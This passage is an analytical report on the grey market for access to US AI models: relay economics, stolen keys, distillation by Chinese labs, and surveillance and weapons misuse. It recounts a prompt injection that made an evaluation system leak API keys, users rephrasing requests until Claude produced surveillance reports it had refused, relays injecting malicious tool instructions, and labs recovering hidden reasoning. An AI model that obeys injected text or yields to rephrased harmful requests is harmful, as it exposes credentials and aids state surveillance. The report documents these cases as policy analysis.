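Qian found professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the customers, but through informal conversations rather than a survey. Zhang and colleagues have firmer evidence about researchers. Among papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these (23%) sent requests to at least one relay. They then searched GitHub for the same relays' addresses and eventually found 187 papers, most by authors at institutions in places such as China. These researchers were evidently not trying to hide their use of relays, since they published the addresses in their code.

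Nobody has counted the customers of the whole market. Even if most are ordinary developers, they may not generate most of the traffic, because a single AI laboratory can send more than a million requests a day.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that two espionage groups linked to China were interested in the same kind of access. UNC5673, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used two freely available programs that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. These let it run a private relay instead of buying access from a public one. UNC6201 tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google does not say whether the script worked or what either group did with the models.

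Sharing a pool of accounts would suit spies even if they could afford ordinary subscriptions, because a supplier that closes a pool for breaking resale rules may never learn that one of its users was a spy. Fraudsters get the same benefit. Anthropic traced most of the accounts behind a network of fake dating apps to proxy networks of Chinese origin.

### How $1 of tokens can sell for 14 cents

Qian reports that relays usually charge about 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 at the supplier's list price. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of 86%. In late 2025, OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A heavy day of programming with four million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens would have cost $8 from OpenAI ($5 plus $3) and 8 yuan, about $1.14, from a relay charging the usual rate. An operator who bought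 those tokens at list price would lose almost $7, so relays must get their tokens for less.

Some operators resell other customers' unused quota, or accounts with corporate or educational discounts. The discounts are genuine, although suppliers forbid the resale. But an operator charging 14 cents per dollar of usage at list price would need a discount of more than 86% to profit from the discount alone.

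Other resellers collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, which Qian puts at $5 for Anthropic's API. A reseller would need 200 such accounts to get tokens worth $1,000 at list price, and would sell them for about $143. The reseller makes money only if each account costs less than about 70 cents to open, which is why the market needs merchants who register accounts in bulk.

Pooled subscriptions may be the largest source that involves no stolen cards or keys. Claude's monthly plan has a fixed price of $200, and its full allowance would cost far more at per-token prices. An operator who divides one plan among several customers recovers the $200 after selling tokens with a list price of $1,400. Qian gives no figure for the plan's usage limits, so it is unclear whether one plan allows that much.

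Operators who use stolen cards or stolen keys get tokens for almost nothing, and the cardholder, the key's owner or the supplier bears the loss. Qian could not establish how much of the market depends on stolen cards and keys.

Operators can also cheat their customers by sending requests to a cheaper model and labelling the answers as Claude's. If the cheaper model costs 5 cents for work that would cost $1 on Claude, an operator who paid list price for Claude and charged 14 cents would have to divert about 90% of the work to break even. Smaller-scale substitution can add to the profit of a relay that already has cheap accounts, but it can't explain the usual price by itself.

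A higher token count can offset a relay's low price per token. Direct customers pay almost nothing for repeated context because the supplier caches it. Relays that keep switching accounts often lose that cache, so their users pay again for text the model has already processed. Some operators may also inflate the count deliberately. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to relays and to the official APIs. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. On a 1,000-token request, even the smallest surplus would raise the count to 5,200 and cancel an 80% discount on the input. Wu and colleagues confirmed from an account balance that one relay charged for the extra tokens, but they could not tell whether it had added hidden text to the requests or had only changed the count.

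The last source of income is selling records of customers' work. A relay can save every request and answer that passes through it, and a coding assistant's logs contain private code, long chains of decisions, and solutions that a programmer has checked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access only attracts customers and that the real profit comes from selling these logs. Qian called systematic harvesting unverified, but a few months later Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such logs from data vendors to train its models.

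The size of the trade in logs is still unknown, as is the price of the logs. Qian argues that relays can charge the lowest prices, 5 or 10% of list price, only if they also earn income from logs. That may be true of a large relay that has run out of cheap accounts. But a small one that runs on free credit or stolen keys could make money at those prices without selling anything else, so customers can't tell from the price alone what is happening to their data.

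### What the buyer receives

Two studies have tested whether relays deliver the models they advertise. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three of the 17 services in their study. Their main tool identifies a model from its answers, much like the classifier Lin and colleagues used on criminal chatbots. In a trial on models the researchers ran themselves, it was right 96% of the time.

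Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model (46%) failed the check. The check has a false alarm rate of 3%, so if all the services were honest, fewer than one combination would fail on average. In six of the eleven failures, the answers looked most like those of a weaker model, and in four they looked most like those of a newer or larger one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

Two services offered a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it. Yet the supposed GPT-5 scored 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a hard mathematics test, which is closer than a model that small should be able to get. The services may have switched between models, or the match may have been wrong.

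Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a test of medical questions, on which it scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of three relays. The answers from all three relays still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers suspect that the relays ran the right model but cut its reasoning short to save money. Qian cites the lower scores as evidence of model swapping and says the researchers audited 17 services, but they tested three. They did not test any Claude model.

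In a study published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model they chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and cheaper models usually miss, asked each question five times, and compared the relay's answers with fresh ones from the official API. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price did not matter, so the result suggests a link with price but does not establish one. Zhang and colleagues had found no link, but they tested only three services and could easily have missed one.

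At the worst relay, "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them. The gap was almost the same when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. At another relay, the gap shrank from 57 percentage points to 28. Only six of the nine suspect relays failed both times, so a customer who tests a relay once may overrate or underrate it.

The test cannot identify which model was substituted, and it would miss some substitutes. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Opus's answers with those of a weak model, the test always detected the substitution. When a quarter of Astra's answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, the test detected it only 4% of the time. The sample also provides little direct evidence about China, because every relay had an English interface and took credit cards or PayPal, and the researchers sent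 all their requests from the United States.

A dishonest relay can do more harm to users of coding assistants, because the assistants carry out instructions returned with the answers. Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless requests, but four relays returned instructions to use tools when the request had forbidden it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a larger study by Liu and colleagues of 428 intermediaries, in which nine (2%) inserted malicious instructions to use tools and 18 (4%) misused credentials that passed through them.

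China's Ministry of State Security warned about the same dangers in June 2026. It said that some relays stored customers' data without adequate encryption, so the data could leak or be sold, and that some could replace premium models with cheaper ones. It also warned of back doors that could be used to steal accounts and watch developers' devices, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, a South China Morning Post report. The ministry has its own reason to discourage relays, since they send Chinese companies' data abroad, and the report includes no service names or counts. But researchers outside China have found evidence of each of these problems. The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms but did not tell them to give up foreign models, which fits Qian's impression that the government has little interest in cutting off access.

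### Keys from AI companies and their customers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has to keep an API key where its software can use it. Copies end up in phone apps, public code, testing systems and packaged server software, and anyone who finds one can send requests at the company's expense. Anthropic says the stolen access sold by fraudulent resellers most often comes from customers who accidentally exposed their keys this way. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys.

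Other affiliates took AI keys from companies they had already broken into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The affiliate with the Android apps also ran a shop for stolen payment cards under a web address that imitated the French national police, and used stolen access to keep developing it.

GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations in Europe, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. At a company that managed political campaigns, the agents copied about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions. The activist rotated through the keys so that the requests blended in with requests from the companies that owned the keys.

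The Russian-speaking criminals whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 targeted AI companies after breaking into hotel-booking and financial businesses, where they had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. Their first AI target was a vendor with an automated system for evaluating models. They planted instructions in material that the system processed, a technique known as prompt injection, which caused it to reveal the vendor's keys for several model suppliers. They then used those keys instead of their own to continue their attacks, and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. Their stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that they tried more than a dozen ways to do so and all failed, and that the stolen keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

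Software that manages keys for several AI suppliers is an especially valuable target. In March 2026, criminals put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used program of this type. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the attack could have exposed many companies' AI keys, but gave no count.

According to Anthropic, criminals can sell a stolen key to brokers, who buy keys for relays, or use it to get computation that someone else pays for, and using it also hides them because the supplier's records point to the legitimate owner. The records presumably pointed to the web developer in the OALABS case, when the man used the developer's copy of Claude Code.

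However, a thief can't get the full value of all three from the same key. A relay that sells one key to hundreds of people will soon run up a bill that the owner notices, so a thief who wants cover has to use the key lightly and not resell it. Taking many keys and using each a little, as the activist did, reduces this conflict.

Some resellers steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole the login details for any Anthropic accounts they had. The group sold these details to other resellers, whose customers could then use the stolen accounts.

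### Distillation through proxy accounts

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A laboratory collects the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student on them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but US suppliers object when a competitor secretly does it with theirs.

On April 23, 2026, the White House released a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had reported in February that a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it attributed further campaigns, with high confidence, to seven Chinese laboratories. It gave enough information on the volumes for five of them to calculate a daily average.

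| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

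Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent almost 3 million requests a day, or over 800 per account. The requests made Claude write out its reasoning before its answers, because a model trained on another model's output learns more from the steps than from the result alone. Anthropic tries to prevent this kind of training by showing customers a summary of the reasoning, but several laboratories found ways to recover the full text. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

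Moonshot and DeepSeek did the reverse of what dishonest relays do by passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from Kimi or a DeepSeek model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Those customers may have received better answers than they paid for, but their code and passwords went to an American company they had not chosen.

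The seventh laboratory, MiniMax, set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's, so Anthropic infers that it exists to collect training data. Anthropic gives no volume for MiniMax or for SenseTime, which bought some of its transcripts.

Qian objected that the White House memo and Anthropic's February report both treated proxies as something a few laboratories had designed for distillation, when a much larger public market already existed. Anthropic's later findings partly support this objection. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as would be expected if the laboratories bought from the same suppliers. MiniMax's shell company fits the White House's description better. The distinction matters for bans because a laboratory that depends on its own accounts loses its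 source when Anthropic closes them, while one that buys logs can keep learning from Claude without an account.

### How much distillation helps

It is less clear how much the student models gained. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improves coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a student model can acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills from transcripts that barely mention those subjects, without acquiring the teacher's safeguards. But Anthropic gives no figures for these effects, and it has a commercial interest in the subject.

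The laboratories' persistence suggests that distillation is useful. Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, and another laboratory tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. But the laboratories may have spent little if the accounts ran on stolen cards and keys, so their persistence does not prove that the benefit was large.

The volume of requests does not measure how much the transcripts improved the companies' models. Most of Z.ai's requests in one ten-day period had Claude clean up material that the company had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant to build its training systems. A model's ranking does not measure the improvement either, because the companies also do their own research. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the transcripts and comparing the two.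 Only the companies can do that with their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

The most worrying case for hacking is GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that produced working attacks on Firefox. Anthropic says that before releasing it, Z.ai turned public records of security flaws into practice problems, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Z.ai had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from those solutions. Whatever it learned from them is now in weights that anyone can download, so closing the accounts will not remove it.

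## Surveillance and military applications on obtained models and chips

When Anthropic closes an account, the user loses access to the model but keeps any software the model has already written. That can be enough for a government, which can run the finished system on its own machines. In the surveillance and weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, some users had Claude build a system, while others had Claude do a system's daily work. A ban affected the second group much more, because they lost the model that was doing the work.

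### A phone surveillance platform in Mali

A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. It collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three of the country's mobile operators, which together have roughly 25 million SIM cards. One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Others recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and match individuals against the national biometric register.

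Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce". Claude designed and wrote the software to the consultant's requirements, work for which the service would presumably have needed a team or a foreign vendor. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the component that writes dossiers no longer requires one, a change the user requested.

The finished platform runs on local machines with a local language model, which Anthropic does not name, so it does not need Claude. The ban stopped the consultant's design work but did not shut down the platform. Anthropic does not report how much traffic the platform captures in practice or how accurate its dossiers are.

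### Chinese offices that use Claude as an analyst

In several Chinese cases, Claude did the daily work itself. One unit collects intelligence on religious communities, including Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic does not say how large the old teams were. An operator gave Claude material in several languages, and Claude turned it into dossiers in Chinese, using a template with a section for each person's exploitable weaknesses.

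A municipal cyber police unit built a system that used Claude Code with custom skills to collect posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A local state security bureau wrote a manual for its own procedure, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

A ban hurts these offices more than it hurt the Malian service, because they lose the model that does the work. But they still have the templates, skills and databases, and could connect them to a Chinese model. Most of the work is translating, summarising and sorting text, so they might lose little by switching.

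Claude's safeguards blocked some of this work. Claude refused to produce one weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning or summoning them for interrogation. In Iran, Claude refused two security units' explicit requests to profile people but wrote many of their tools, because those requests looked more like ordinary programming. One tool was a Firefox extension, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that harvested the identities of social network users.

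Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Cheaper surveillance can still reach more people, because an office that once had to choose whom to investigate may no longer have to choose.

### Weapons software in Yemen and China

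A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code to develop guidance and control software for rockets and missiles. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group already had hardware and relevant expertise, so Claude mostly took the place of software engineers.

The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline, so it could continue some of its work after the ban, but without Claude to write and correct its code.

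A defence researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules that model an opponent's radars and air defences and rank which to suppress first. Anthropic links the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Claude worked on both the logic and the interface over 12 versions. The researcher also connected the software to a model running on an internal network, so it could keep using a language model without Anthropic. Anthropic does not report that any military unit has adopted the software.

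### From ChatBIT to DeepSeek

Researchers at the same academy had earlier helped adapt an American open-weight model. In November 2024, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a military chatbot that six Chinese researchers described in a paper that June. They further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records to answer questions and help process intelligence. They claimed that it did better than some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using the chatbot. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but had little effect once the researchers had their own copy of the model.

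ChatBIT is now mostly of historical interest, because Chinese companies have since released far stronger open-weight models. But the PLA still uses some American work. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B", probably the model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1.

Military researchers also distil American models directly. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. In one paper, members of a military intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, and the finished model could run entirely inside military networks.

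The American models in these examples were not at the frontier. The paper that used GPT-3.5 came out in 2025, when that model was badly out of date. Researchers at another university used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to generate training data for monitoring social media. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the same Reuters report, also mentions distilling an image-processing model to fit on a drone. That work may not have involved an American model.

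### Papers, tenders and systems in service

Most of the public evidence on the PLA and DeepSeek consists of research papers and procurement tenders. These show what researchers have tried and what military units want to buy, but they don't show that soldiers use the resulting systems.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News, and could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement platform posts every day, but the most sensitive purchases probably never appear there.

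The notices are more informative about intended uses than about scale. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that these documents don't allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

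Newer notices list more models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by two US House committees. In May, a PLA project called for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on an internal network without internet access, where staff would use them to develop software and agents. Naming four model families suggests the buyer wanted to be able to switch between them, as users of free agent platforms can.

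The committees also cite a July 10 notice for a cyber range (a network for practising attacks and defence) that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice in Anhui province. The two notices may be for the same project, so counting notices could overstate the number of systems.

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The report's table of contents (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) lists a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have said. They have "moderate confidence" that visits to Z.ai (Zhipu) by people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit indicate a channel between the unit and the company. But the unit could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without such a channel.

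Some evidence suggests that systems have moved beyond the tender stage. Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA, and that an official at a fighter aircraft design institute said his team was already using DeepSeek in its research. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* goes further, describing the PLA as "standardizing" on DeepSeek and reporting early uses in the field. One of its examples is an autonomous support vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco has shown publicly, though this does not prove that any unit has received the vehicle or that it works in combat.

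### How many agents a thousand chips can run

Even when a model's weights are free, each additional user or agent needs a share of the chips' time. A rough calculation shows when this becomes a serious limit. Suppose an army runs a large open-weight model on servers with eight chips each. The following numbers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any real system:

- Each agent generates 500,000 tokens a day and reads 5 million new ones, such as files and the output of its tools.
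- A server can generate 5,000 tokens a second or read 50,000, shared among all its agents. (Reading is faster because the chips can process many input tokens at once.)
- Demand varies and machines fail, so each server does useful work for half of the day, or 43,200 seconds.

Each agent then needs 100 seconds of server time a day to generate tokens (500,000 ÷ 5,000) and another 100 to read them (5,000,000 ÷ 50,000). One server can support 216 agents (43,200 ÷ 200). A thousand chips make 125 servers, which can support 27,000 agents.

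The result depends heavily on the first two assumptions. An agent that writes software all day might use ten times as many tokens, and older chips or poorly tuned software might deliver a fifth of the throughput.

| Agents per thousand chips | 5.5 million tokens per agent per day | 55 million tokens per agent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed throughput | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| One-fifth of that throughput | 5,400 | 540 |

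Small operations need few chips. The PLA laboratory that wanted to run DeepSeek-70B asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, or two servers, which could support about 430 agents on the first set of assumptions. The attack on Japanese organisations with CyberStrikeAI used 44 agents. If the Chinese religious affairs office produced 5,000 investigations a month, and each took one agent a full day, it would need about 167 agents at a time, which one server could run.

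Giving an agent to everyone in a large organisation is much harder. The PLA has about two million active personnel, so one agent each would take roughly 74,000 chips at the assumed throughput, or 370,000 at a fifth of that throughput. Both figures assume steady demand. A crisis would require more chips, because many units would want their agents to work hardest at the same time.

A model's size also sets a minimum number of chips needed to run it, however few people use it. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, so a thousand chips could hold at most 15 copies. A small model, however, can run on the weapon itself. A team of Russian freelancers whom Anthropic banned was developing attack drones with a small onboard language model that could select targets and order a detonation without human approval. The team had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it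 onto circuit boards.

### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

McFaul and Bresnick found that PLA units made hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has argued that the Chinese military can't rely on American chips and does not need them. The requests show that some units still want the chips, but don't show how many they received.

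Smuggling can supply chips that American export rules would keep from a military buyer, and CSET describes AI chip smuggling as large-scale. A smuggled chip performs as well as a legal one, so on the assumptions above, every thousand would support another 27,000 agents. But the buyer may have trouble getting repairs or replacements, and cannot plan a large data centre around deliveries that might stop.

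Renting avoids the need to own chips at all. In July 2024, a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 processors. The Russian drone team also rented a machine with graphics processors to train a model. Renting suits training and simulation, which end after days or weeks. It suits a permanent military service less well, because the owner of the chips can end the contract, and a network with no internet access can't use a remote data centre. (Whether American export rules should cover remote access is a separate dispute.)

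Using Chinese chips avoids dependence on a foreign supplier. Sunny Cheung told Reuters that the PLA had increased its use of contractors who claim to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm this, according to NewsX, but it found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the largest winners of DeepSeek contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors.

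If domestic chips had a fifth of the assumed throughput, the PLA would need 5,000 of them to run 27,000 agents. That may be acceptable for a few important systems, but a force-wide service would compete with Chinese companies for chips. The PLA can also benefit from American chips it doesn't own. McFaul and Bresnick point out that many of the models it wants, including DeepSeek's, were trained on them.

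### Do applications decide military advantage?

McFaul and Bresnick report that many Chinese strategists believe the force that develops and adopts AI better will have an advantage in future wars. On this view, a military with a slightly weaker model could still win by putting it into more systems sooner. In a related argument about industry, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says that open models make AI cheap to deploy in factories, logistics networks and robots, where it generates data from real use.

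The argument applies only partly to armed forces. A logistics office can use an agent every day and correct its mistakes, but an air-defence unit can rarely test one against a real enemy. If units run their models on isolated networks, each may also learn only from its own errors. Still, the PLA seems willing to experiment. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied thousands of its requests from 2023 and 2024 and urge the United States to respond to China's use of prototypes and fast purchasing.

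Andrew Lohn of CSET disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), arguing that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn better AI into victory. A separate CSET study of military coalitions found that the main obstacles to AI decision-support systems were political or bureaucratic. That evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and a single national army may have fewer such problems.

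PLA researchers have technical doubts. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations that found unpredictable delays, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and samples too small to support firm conclusions. Experts at an artillery and air-defence academy wrote that R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the two have the same number of parameters. If specialists confuse the models, their papers are weak evidence of how well the PLA could use them.

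How much these obstacles matter depends on the task. A state that wants to monitor its population often already has the data, or can order companies to hand it over. Mali's intelligence service had access to the mobile operators and state registries, and mainly lacked engineers, whom Claude could replace. Surveillance agencies may also tolerate mistakes, because the person harmed by a false dossier can rarely complain, whereas a commander who trusts a bad target assignment may lose soldiers or hit the wrong side.

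Obtained models will therefore probably affect surveillance, intelligence analysis and software development sooner than combat. Even outside combat, adoption can be slow. Cheung and Lau found in 2025 that most police applications of DeepSeek were still pilots, and that local police mainly used it to draft documents.

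## Manus and rules based on who owns an AI company

A government can benefit from a foreign AI model without obtaining the model, by influencing a company whose product runs on it. This is one reason governments and model suppliers have rules about who may own, fund or buy an AI company. Several of these rules have affected Manus, an agent platform. Its founders started in China and built the product partly on an American model. An American firm then invested, Meta bought the company, and the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The dispute was over who should own Manus and had little to do with what its users had done.

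### A company that changed hands twice

Manus is an AI agent owned by Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it released the product in March 2025. A user describes a task, such as researching a market or building a website, and the agent browses the web, writes code and returns the finished work. Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Butterfly Effect had fine-tuned some of the models it used.

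The Silicon Valley firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment. In May, *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (Semafor, 2025) reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether new restrictions on investment in Chinese AI covered the deal. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury because several law firms had advised that it didn't need to.

That summer, Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore and laid off most of its employees in China. In December, Meta announced it was buying the company for more than $2 billion. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that Manus had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launch. Meta said no ties to Chinese investors would remain.

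The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026 and in March barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the purchase. Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its own products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind, and that the order was mostly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a Xi-Trump summit.

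The companies separated anyway. From the start of June, Meta kept Manus's staff out of its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus's tools, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Tencent and other early investors had already received their share of Meta's payment, so Manus's founders looked into raising about $1 billion to buy the company back.

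Manus resumed independent operations on September 1. On October 8, it announced raising more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, as AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports. Earlier press reports had valued it at $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid. Manus had never offered its service in China, but it is now hiring in Beijing to build products for the Chinese market. One founder, Xiao Hong, has registered a new software company there under his sole ownership, according to 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司* (2026).

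### Does the American investment rule cover a wrapper?

The Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, which took effect in January 2025, applies to Americans who invest in Chinese companies working on certain technologies. Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is covered. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the current rules sort AI investments into three groups:

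- Americans may not invest if the AI is for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or if training it took a very large amount of computation.
- They must notify the Treasury if the AI is for certain other uses, or if its training passed a lower threshold of computation.
- They may make any other AI investment without telling the Treasury.

Benchmark's lawyers put Manus in the last group. They called it a wrapper and argued that it did not advance AI in China, because it did not train the models it used. They also argued that it wasn't really Chinese. Its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its employees worked in four countries, and its data was on servers that Western companies operated outside China.

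The argument about location was the weaker of the two. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the current rules also cover a company if at least half of its revenue, income or spending is attributable to covered affiliates. A Cayman parent that spent most of its money on a Chinese subsidiary could therefore be covered, but only if the subsidiary did AI work that the rules restrict. So the case depended on whether building a wrapper counts as developing AI.

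Semafor gives some reasons to think that Manus was doing more than using other companies' models. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and he had earlier published open models intended to reproduce OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. With more money, Manus might plausibly have found better ways to get results by running a model many times, since scaffolds and extra computation can add a lot to a fixed model. But the rules had thresholds for training and none for improvements of this kind, so the lawyers' reading was reasonable even if it missed the most likely way for Manus to advance AI.

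On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new rules that would remove this defence. They would ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's capability or purpose. (The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", as a September executive order requires.) A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model, for example by building an agent on it, would count as a developer. The only express exception is for companies that use an off-the-shelf system internally and non-commercially.

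The argument about location would also become harder to make, because a company's principal place of business could be wherever its managers direct its activities. An offshore company run mainly from China could therefore be covered. According to The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the maximum civil penalty would be twice the value of the deal or about $250,000, whichever is greater, and the Treasury could force the investor to sell. The penalty on a $75 million investment could reach $150 million.

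The Treasury says it defined the category broadly because no single measure can yet distinguish advanced models and because it has become harder to isolate what a system is for. This is partly an argument about enforcement, so the proposal doesn't show that the Treasury considers every wrapper dangerous. The drawback is how much the rule covers. Holland & Knight expects the ban to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product, and the definition also includes industrial robots and autonomous vehicles. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that has mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

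The Treasury set a deadline of December 7, 2026 for comments, and the current rules remain in force until it finishes new ones.

### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled customers

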